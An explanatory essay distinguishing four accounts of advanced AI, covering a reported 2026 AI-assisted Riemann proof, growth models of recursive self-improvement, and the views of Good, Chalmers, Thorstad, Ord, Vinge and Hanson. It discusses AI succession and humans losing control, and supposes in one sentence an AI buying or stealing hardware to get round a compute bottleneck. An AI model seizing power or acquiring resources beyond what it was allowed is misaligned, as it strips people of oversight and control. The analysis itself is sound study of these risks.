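# Intelligence explosion, singularity, superintelligence and succession: how four accounts of advanced AI differ and what each means for planning

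## Four accounts of advanced AI and the words they share

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to transform the world have at least four different things in mind. One is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems at an ever faster pace. Another is the singularity, a word with several meanings. In the most popular one, human minds eventually merge with machines. A third is superintelligence, a level of ability far above that of humans, however it is reached. A fourth is succession, in which AI takes humanity's place in holding power and shaping the future. People often use these words as if they named a single event, but a government or company that prepares for one may be poorly prepared for the others.

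### Three statements from one weekend

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI business, replied on X to a joke about the proof: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." El Cronista, in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), noted that Musk named no model and gave no specific evidence.

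The same day, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a longer essay on X, and TheWrap printed its main passages in *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. "Superintelligence is arriving," Wang wrote. In his view, the remaining gaps before AI greatly surpasses people in every field are domain-specific know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, and no longer intelligence. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement by AI, or of a system a thousand times smarter than they are. He concluded that society should not accept a "handover" to AI.

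Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, mocked Musk's claim within hours, calling the technology "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" in a post that NDTV printed in full in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). LeCun wrote that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, even though the companies have billions of hours of training data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. He added that robots cannot come close to what an eight-year-old does without training.

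Musk's first sentence is a claim about ability. His second might be about a process, a limit on foresight or a merger; he did not say which. In Wang's essay, the word "arriving" places the ability in the near future. Self-improvement is a process, which Wang treats as a separate danger from a vastly smarter system. A handover is a fate, and Wang adds the judgement that people should refuse it. The next day he added a forecast, writing that "this path is not inevitable" in a post included in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

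LeCun disputed only the ability. His examples are strong evidence against the view that AI already surpasses people at everything, but almost no evidence against Wang's worry about self-improvement, because a system that cannot drive a car might still be very good at AI research. One reader replied that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training. That is a fair point about the 20 hours, but it does not explain why billions of hours of driving data have not been enough.

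### What the proof established

Wang based his argument on the proof. According to The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, he considers AI research far less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so he expects AI models to automate that research and then improve themselves. Press reports conflict on what Alpöge and Claude did, so it is unclear how far the proof supports his argument.

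The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where its value is zero) determine how the primes fall along the number line. Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that bear on the primes lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument, but published no ordinary proof. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the Lean community blog. They had confirmed that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof.

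Some outlets published outdated reports. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, called the claim unverified after the certification had appeared. Outlook India described the hypothesis as unsolved and cited a different result, which Anthropic had announced in August. Anthropic said that an unreleased version of Claude, told to try to prove the hypothesis, had failed but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The company did not expect those techniques to lead to a full proof.

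TechRadar, in *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*, also told readers not to regard the proof as confirmed, while reporting that it had passed extensive automated checks of its logic. Some caution is reasonable because mathematicians do not yet understand the argument and, as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* explains, nobody has produced a conventional written version. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

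The proof was also joint work. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, and says he found a chain of mathematical transformations to replace the technique that fails for whole numbers. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, quoted his remark that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and his admission that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude supplied. This is good evidence that an AI model can take steps in mathematics beyond the reach of the expert directing it, but not that an AI can choose and complete a research programme alone, and still less that one can surpass people in every field.

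Wang's step from mathematics to AI research is weaker than it looks. A proof has a fixed target and a machine can check it, but much AI research has neither advantage. Researchers must decide what is worth trying and then wait for experiments, and Wang lists experimentation among the remaining gaps. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding, but also points out that this kind of mathematics resembles the optimisation used to improve AI models. Nobody yet knows which consideration matters more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, took the more pessimistic view and called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerous AI.

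### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work at human level. Definitions vary, and the wording changes what counts as evidence. Outlook India's definition requires human performance across "most" cognitive tasks. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses a different term, "powerful AI". He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and has every interface available to a remote worker. LeCun's examples from driving and robotics would be weak evidence against a claim to have built powerful AI.

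Transformative AI is AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition depends only on effects, so a system could qualify without matching people at everything. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has made a similar comparison for AGI, which he thinks is possible within five years and expects to be "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed". He also said at the close of a keynote in May 2026 that humanity is standing in the foothills of the singularity. The Decoder reported both remarks in *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026).

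Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this definition standard with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has defined it as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". A system slightly better than people at everything would meet Zuckerberg's definition but not Bostrom's. The reverse might be true of a system that is vastly better at nearly everything but clumsy in one or two fields. Donald Trump uses the word more loosely to mean AI, and Common Dreams had to explain that Wang did not mean it that way.

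Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next. It has begun in a weak form, since AI systems already write code, run experiments and analyse results for their developers. No AI system has yet developed its successor without people. An intelligence explosion requires the process to become powerful enough to make AI ability rise faster and faster.

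### Four accounts and four questions

The intelligence explosion is an account of how machine ability rises, not of what people do afterwards. I. J. Good, a British statistician, proposed in the 1960s that a machine good enough at designing machines would design a better one, which would design a better one still, and so on. The outcome depends on whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

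The singularity, in the version that the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised, has a broader cause. Advances in computing, biology and brain science speed up further advances, following smooth curves, until people join their minds to machines through implants or by copying themselves into computers. The most capable beings afterwards are therefore at least partly human. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge used the same word for a point beyond which people cannot predict events, and mathematicians use it for a quantity that becomes infinite at a finite date.

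Superintelligence refers to a level of ability, however AI reaches it. AI might get there by improving itself or through ordinary research by human engineers. According to AISafety.info, an educational site about risks from AI, Yudkowsky now thinks that human-made improvements could bring large leaps in ability before self-improvement takes over. A superintelligent system might obey its owners, obey nobody or share power with people.

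Succession concerns who ends up holding power. AI could take humanity's place by force or because people gradually hand over decisions. Some writers dread this outcome and others welcome it. Succession need not involve human extinction or even hardship. Ekonomist's *Elon Musk’tan yapay zeka uyarısı* summarises, in Turkish, an interview in which Musk said that people may completely lose control of AI within ten years and be to AI what chimpanzees are to humans. He still thought the most likely result was abundance for everyone.

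Four questions separate the accounts. In the table, "open" means that the account is compatible with several answers.

| Account | What drives the change? | Who is most capable afterwards? | What becomes of humans? | How much can people foresee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | AI improving AI | AI systems | Open | The direction, but hardly the pace or the end point |
| Singularity (Kurzweil's sense) | Many technologies accelerating together | Humans merged with machines | They become part of what follows | A good deal, by extending trends |
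| Superintelligence | Open | An intellect far above the human | Open | Open; Vinge thought very little |
| Succession | Open | Usually AI | They lose their place as the holders of power | Open |

The last row includes "usually" because people could hand power to systems no smarter than themselves, for instance if those systems are cheaper or faster. Arguments most often go wrong at the open entries. Someone who moves from "AI will far exceed us" to either "AI will replace us" or "AI will serve us" has filled in an open entry without giving a reason.

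### Why the words cause confusion

The word "singularity" has long caused confusion. Yudkowsky (2007) divided talk of it into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claim of the Accelerating Change school is that technological change accelerates itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date future inventions with fair precision. The Event Horizon school, Vinge's, notes that human brains have produced all progress so far, and expects minds smarter than ours to make a much stranger world. Its strong claim is that the future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable, because a person would have to be as smart as they are to predict what they would do, just as a person would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep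 Blue to know where it would move.

The core claim of the third school, the Intelligence Explosion, is that smarter minds can use their added intelligence to become smarter still. Yudkowsky compared the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. Such a series keeps growing until it meets a physical limit. If each improvement instead led on average to half of another, the series would fade out after about two improvements in total for every one that started it.

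Yudkowsky mainly observed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Anyone who forecasts the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both the strong Event Horizon claim, which rules out such forecasts, and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, under which progress would depart from that trend. Those two claims also conflict with each other, since a future cannot be absolutely unpredictable if ability will predictably surge to its physical limits. The Event Horizon claim is the most vulnerable of the three, because an outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not, as when a spectator who cannot foresee Deep Blue's moves can still foresee that it will win.

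These schools only partly match the four accounts. Two are about what drives the change and one is about how much people can foresee, so the scheme leaves out succession and treats superintelligence as a stage in that change. Yudkowsky also complained of a "fourth meaning", the vague idea that an enormous, unspecified event is coming. Musk's "Welcome to the Singularity" is hard to distinguish from this meaning. AISafety.info reports that researchers working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend, now seldom use the word "singularity".

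"Replacement" causes a different problem because it has two meanings that can fit the same sentence. It can mean that AI does the work people are paid for while people remain owners, citizens and rulers, or that AI takes over as ruler, which is succession. Zuckerberg (2025), in *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta*, meant the replacement of workers when he objected to rivals who want to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output". A few paragraphs later he warned of superintelligence as "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society", which could mean that people lose their jobs or that they lose their say in how society runs. Wang's "handover of society" sounds more like succession. The distinction matters in practice because a state can compensate people for lost wages out of what the machines produce, but people who have lost political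 power have no obvious way to make anyone pay them.

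## The intelligence explosion: AI that improves AI

Recursive self-improvement becomes an intelligence explosion only if each improvement makes later ones come faster. AI already contributes to its own improvement in a small way. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that AI has found better algorithms for training neural networks and designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices. It is much harder to show whether such gains will speed up later ones, and people have argued about this since 1965.

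### Good's argument

I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

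His definition guarantees less than that. If people built the first such machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it can presumably build something better than itself, which gives one further step. The size of the step after that, and how long it would take, depend on engineering and don't follow from the definition. Suppose the first machine improves on its makers by 10%, the second improves on the first by 5%, the third improves on the second by 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would be better than the last, but the total improvement would never exceed about 21%.

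Good's paper opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building the machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, but only if it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers usually leave out this condition, though Gizmodo includes it.

### Chalmers's premises and defeaters

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that a sceptic would have to say which part is false. (He uses "singularity" to mean Good's explosion.) He distinguished three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

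1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument does not depend on a short timetable. Every line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational. People might decide against building AI+ or forbid it, or an AI+ might realise that a successor would not be in its interests. Chalmers considered motivational defeaters the most likely. His conclusion therefore allows that an explosion may be possible but never happen.

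He supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise relies on what he called extendible methods. If a learning algorithm produces human-level AI, for example, engineers can soon improve the algorithm or run it for longer. Brain simulation isn't extendible in this way, because a better simulation only reproduces the same brain more accurately.

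The argument depends mostly on its third premise. This premise relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system that is 10% more intelligent than its maker can always design one that is 10% more intelligent again, successive systems will eventually exceed any given level of intelligence. Chalmers needed this to hold for only a hundred or so generations, if the gains were large enough.

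Chalmers offered little evidence for the proportionality thesis. His main example was that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objected that this is a single point on a curve, from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were available. He added that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still could not have designed a computer, so the example does not link intelligence to design ability. Both objections seem right. Chalmers thought his argument might largely depend on the thesis, and in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) he expressed mild disappointment that none of the commentators in a symposium of 26 articles on his paper had focused on it.

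The same reply includes a parody of Good's argument that a teacher suggested. A "superteacher" would be better than anyone at teaching, including teaching teachers, so there should be a "teaching explosion". There has not been one, perhaps because a pupil's brain has limits and a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Good's argument has the same form, so its form alone cannot make it convincing. Its supporters need to show that designing AI differs from teaching in the relevant ways.

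Chalmers also showed that the argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. That link might fail, and programming ability could explode while the ability to settle political disputes hardly improved. Alexandr Wang assumes such a link when he reasons from a mathematical proof to automated AI research.

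### Software, chips and factories

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI improves. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and the refinements developers make after the main training. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so the same factories make better chips. In the chip-production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run more factories.

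The table gives their estimates, including the odds that progress would keep speeding up once AI had taken over the work. The last column counts factors of ten in effective compute, which combines raw computing power with gains in software efficiency.

| Loop | Main delay | Odds that this loop alone accelerates | Odds together with the loops above it | Further growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
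| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | About 50% | – | About 13 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | About 65% | About 75% | About 6 more |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 90% | About 5 more, and another 9 with solar energy captured in space |

The software loop would probably start first because all the work is virtual and AI companies have data on how their own staff do it. The production loop would be the slowest but also the most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in robot design adds to that growth. So even if software alone cannot sustain an explosion, a slower one could still happen through factories.

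These odds are the authors' judgements and do not account for regulation or conflict. The authors called the analysis behind the odds, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a "rough research note" and said they had less confidence in its methods and conclusions.

### A growth model

Economists have a standard way to describe how strongly present ability speeds further improvement, and several recent models of AI progress borrow it:

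dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is the ability of AI, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, k sets the overall pace, and r is the returns parameter. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, so each doubling takes as long as the last and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

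Small differences in r eventually matter enormously. Let A start at 1 and let k be 1 a year:

| | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | 2.5 | 10 | 19 | 32 |
| r = 1 | 2.7 | 20 | 55 | 148 |
| r = 1.2 | 3.1 | 98 | 3,125 | infinite |

For r = 0.8, the solution is A = (1 + 0.2t)^5, where t is the time in years, so A reaches 32 after five years. For r = 1.2, it is A = 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5, which grows without limit as t approaches five years. After one year, however, the highest value is less than 25% above the lowest, a gap too small to show which curve AI ability is following, given the usual noise in measurements.

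The value of r depends on two opposing effects, which the economist Charles Jones built into a model of research in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their individual productivity. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, describes crowding. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the work done, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find as knowledge advances.

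With human researchers, better technology does not directly create more of them. With AI researchers it does. If C is the available computing power and A measures how efficiently AI turns it into research, then L = C × A. Replacing L in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant that serves as k, so r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates towards a singularity exactly when λ is larger than β, that is, when the growing number of digital researchers more than offsets the growing difficulty of the work.

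Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. When A doubles, the number of digital researchers doubles too, which alone would raise A's percentage growth rate by about 52%. But ideas also become harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by about 24%. The net effect is a growth rate about 15% higher, and r is 1.2. If β were 0.8, the growth rate would fall by about 13% each time A doubled, and r would be 0.8.

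Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of research effort has produced about 1.2 doublings of AI software performance, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In Jones's model, that figure corresponds to λ divided by β, not to r. It exceeds 1 whenever r does, but with λ at 0.6, a ratio of 1.2 would make r only 1.1. The range includes both accelerating and fading growth. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* interprets such evidence similarly, saying that returns could be below the threshold but that there is a good chance they are above it.

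Ord points out that A in this model is efficiency, so the model describes a rapidly growing workforce of digital researchers who don't need to become any smarter. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Nobody has yet produced a comparable model of an explosion in intelligence itself.

### The time each loop takes

The equation assumes that improvement is continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, designing, training and testing a new model takes time, and the model can't contribute to its successor until that work is done. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time, and he shows that it changes what growth is possible.

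With r = 2 and the same starting values as before, A becomes infinite after exactly one year in the continuous model. If each turn of the loop instead takes a year and adds A squared to A at the end, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. This grows faster than any exponential, but A is finite on every date because only finitely many turns fit into any fixed period and each adds a finite amount.

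Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if each round of improvement is shorter than the last. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a case in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI takes over the research behind the doubling. The first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … add up to 4, so there would be infinitely many doublings in four years.

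Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as logically separate from an intelligence explosion, since the researchers become faster without becoming cleverer. The two would reinforce each other if they happened together.

Suppose, however, that no doubling can take less than three months, because making the new chips takes that long. The first four doublings still take 3.75 years, and the fifth takes another three months. At the four-year mark, where Solomonoff's series reaches infinity, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, speed doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth at a factor of 16 a year. After five years, computers are 512 times as fast as at the start. Growth is still extremely fast, but its percentage rate no longer rises.

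Ord's theorem gives the general rule for a model with separate turns. Ability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each turn multiplies ability by a huge and growing factor. If they shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01 for the nth turn, their sum is finite, and even tiny, diminishing gains produce a singularity as long as they add up to an infinite total. If the first turn takes a year, that singularity arrives after about 101 years.

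The first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, shows how much generation time matters. As Yudkowsky (2013) describes it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the neutrons released promptly had been enough on their own to reach 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

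Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model within seconds, but he expects the gains from that to run out quickly if the model stays the same. In his sketch, growth starts at the pace of human research and accelerates as AI shortens the generation time. Once that time can't get any shorter, growth continues as a much faster exponential, then levels off near some ceiling.

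This correction makes infinite growth less plausible but leaves the practical worry largely intact. If AI made research ten times as fast and then stopped accelerating it, developers would still make a decade of progress every year. Ord also warns against reading too much into a period of rising growth rates. Monthly gains of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be faster than exponential, but that pattern would never produce a singularity, however long it continued.

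### Diminishing returns

Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991 developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves and that AIs doing research would face it too. Even a mild decline in returns becomes severe when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

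The growth model already includes this effect as β, so the objection succeeds only if β is large enough to outweigh the growth in digital labour. That is far from certain. Computer chips, one of Thorstad's own examples, show that research productivity can fall steeply while returns stay well above what an accelerating loop needs. He notes that the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept Moore's law going by using far more labour and capital. An 18-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That is about five doublings of performance for each doubling of effort, roughly the figure Davidson and colleagues give for hardware.

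Davidson and colleagues concede that the ratio would be lower if thinking increased without more money and equipment, and would fall further as chips approach physical limits. Chips may also have been an unusually good case, since the drug figures suggest that returns in other fields can be very poor.

Yudkowsky calls the pessimistic outcome an "intelligence fizzle". In his illustration, engineers build AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies achieve only slightly more than one because the easy discoveries have already been made. He bases his own argument for high returns on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, although the brain was already more advanced. He admits that this version of the argument is heavily oversimplified. It is also weak evidence about AI research, because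 evolution changes brains by mutation and selection and has no stock of ideas to use up.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. A 2022 survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration found that exponential growth in computing power had brought at most linear improvement. This depends partly on the scale used. Chess and Go ratings use the logarithmic Elo scale, so a linear rise in Elo means that a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Ord uses this example to show that "linear" and "exponential" can describe the same progress. His point does not refute the results for weather or oil. But the loop depends on how much faster research becomes, which none of these scores measures.

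Thorstad raises a similar objection to Nick Bostrom's defence of a rapid takeoff. Bostrom holds that the speed of improvement equals the quality-weighted effort that goes into AI divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement requires. Thorstad accepts several of Bostrom's reasons to expect low recalcitrance at first. For instance, engineers could soon make the first simulated brain run faster, and an AI trained on a small collection of texts would learn from a large library. But such early gains are weak evidence that recalcitrance would stay low while intelligence grew a thousandfold, and Bostrom concedes that improvements to simulated brains might soon bring diminishing returns.

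Thorstad argues more broadly that a claim of sustained, accelerating growth is extraordinary and needs equally strong evidence. He points to a famous model from 1960 that fitted a hyperbola to world population, which implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations instead expects it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100. The comparison is a fair objection to simply extending a curve, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that automated research would compress several years of progress into one, which requires neither a hyperbola nor growth over many orders of magnitude.

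### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. In the formula for r, the supply of chips is fixed and experiments have no separate term. If the research workforce doubles while the supply of chips stays the same, each digital researcher has half as much computing power for testing, and the digital researchers also need chips to run.

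Thorstad, drawing on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, describes the general problem as one of bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the last tenth cannot go any faster, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. In AI, if a new model took nine months of research and coding and then three months of training, infinitely fast researchers would make the work only four times as fast, because training would still take three months.

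There are several replies. According to Davidson and colleagues, refinements made after the main training take far less time than the training itself, so part of the loop doesn't have to wait for a new training run. If a more efficient training method needs half the computing power, the same chips can run two experiments instead of one. Better researchers may also choose their experiments more wisely. Yudkowsky adds that a capable AI, unlike a pile of uranium, would look for ways around an obstacle, perhaps by buying or stealing access to more hardware. The chip loops could also increase the supply of computing power, though that takes months or years.

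The disagreement is about how far reasoning can replace experiments. If it can replace most of them, adding AI researchers keeps speeding up progress even with a fixed stock of chips. If every advance needs some large-scale testing, the supply of chips limits progress and extra researchers achieve little. Past progress is a poor guide because, as Davidson and colleagues note, major advances have so far come with exponential increases in computing power, data and human effort together. It is hard to tell what any one of these would have achieved without the others.

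The speed-up could be large even with a bottleneck. According to 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson estimated in March 2025 that automation would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. His model included both the returns to research and the constraints on it. The lower figure is close to the fourfold gain in the example above. A threefold speed-up would strain any institution that needs a year to react, but it is far from a singularity.

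### Physical limits

No physical process can grow without end. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times the width of an atom, that densely packed circuits risk overheating, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Most forecasters he cites expected Moore's law to end within the decade or thought it had already ended. If AI progress depends on hardware, it should slow as hardware nears these limits.

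Few defenders of the intelligence explosion dispute that it would eventually stop. But Chalmers argues that human intelligence is unlikely to be near the limit, since it would be surprising if evolution had reached the maximum only recently. He adds that speed alone could make AI much more capable. A machine that did in one second what took the Manhattan Project's scientists years would be far beyond any human group, even if it reasoned no better than they did.

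Davidson and colleagues estimate that software has room to improve by 13 factors of ten, which they convert into about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Better chips would add about two jumps, and more factories would add between two and five. The conversion assumes that each jump will keep requiring about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. The large figures can mislead because they measure growth in effective compute rather than in intelligence.

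An intelligence explosion might stop well before any limit set by physics. Ord lists several limits it could reach first, including the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, gaps in the training data, and flaws in the AI that starts the process. Recent AI progress has relied heavily on training with tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. He suggests that performance may level off where no such check exists, even with unlimited computing power. The explosion could then end with AI far ahead of people in some fields and behind them in others.

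## The singularity: accelerating change and the merging of human minds with machines

In Good's intelligence explosion, machines redesign machines without human involvement. In the most popular account of the singularity, people take part by connecting their minds to the machines or copying themselves into them. Vernor Vinge, who popularized the word, used it differently. He thought that minds smarter than ours, whether machine or human, would bring a future that nobody today can foresee.

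### Vinge's four routes

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA symposium, lists four ways science might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

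Only the first route is AI in the ordinary sense. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and thought it was very likely an easier route than AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. One of the projects he proposed was to let teams of one person and one computer enter chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, and for some years such teams could beat the best programs. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little, so amplification, at least in chess, was a temporary stage between human and machine superiority.

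Whichever route came first, Vinge expected the new minds to create still smarter ones in less time. He compared this change to the arrival of human thought in evolution. People can test possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test them by letting animals live or die. He argued that another such step would make existing models of the world useless. Science-fiction writers who tried to imagine what would follow had already met "an opaque wall across the future."

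He distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-like mind running very fast. A "strongly superhuman" mind differs from ours as ours differs from a dog's, and he doubted that a thousand years of thinking by a sped-up dog's mind would produce any human insight. His claim about the wall depends on the strong kind, because a fast human mind would still want and understand roughly what people do.

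Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity did not occur. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex machines, leading to a golden age and an end of progress. Processor clock speeds did stall in the mid-2000s, but computing power kept growing because manufacturers used more processors in parallel.

### Hanson's reply

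The economist Robin Hanson answered in 1998 that Vinge had combined two doubtful claims. One is that smarter minds produce still smarter minds ever faster. Hanson objected that cheaper or quicker thinking lowers the cost of certain kinds of production once, which raises output once. Suppose a new thinking machine adds 50% to the output of an economy that grows by 3% a year. That jump alone would not make the economy grow by more than 3% in later years. Computers had made engineers far more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the chips the engineers had to design also became more complicated.

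That evidence comes from a period in which better chips did not produce more engineers. Once AI does the engineering, better chips will add engineering capacity, and whether the gains build up will depend on the growth model's returns parameter. Hanson's objection shows that faster thinking alone is not enough, but it does not settle the case in which engineering produces more capacity to think.

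Hanson also rejected the claim that people would understand the new minds no better than goldfish understand people. Goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly, whereas people have language and general theories of minds and machines, and groups of people already run systems that no single member understands. He expected the future to be harder to predict the further ahead people look, as it always is, but with no point beyond which they could foresee nothing.

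Some constraints apply to any mind. A superintelligence cannot send signals faster than light, needs energy and materials, and must bargain or compete with any rivals. Forecasters can therefore rule out some futures even when they cannot predict which of the rest will happen. Vinge's wall is better understood as a warning about detailed predictions than as a limit on all foresight.

### Kurzweil's law

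Ray Kurzweil is much more confident about the future than Vinge. "The Six Epochs", the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), defined the singularity as a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil derived this idea from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolution speeds up because each stage uses the products of the previous one to build the next. Chemistry produced DNA, DNA-guided evolution produced brains, and brains produced technology. He expected technology to merge with human intelligence in a fifth epoch and then spread through the universe in a sixth.

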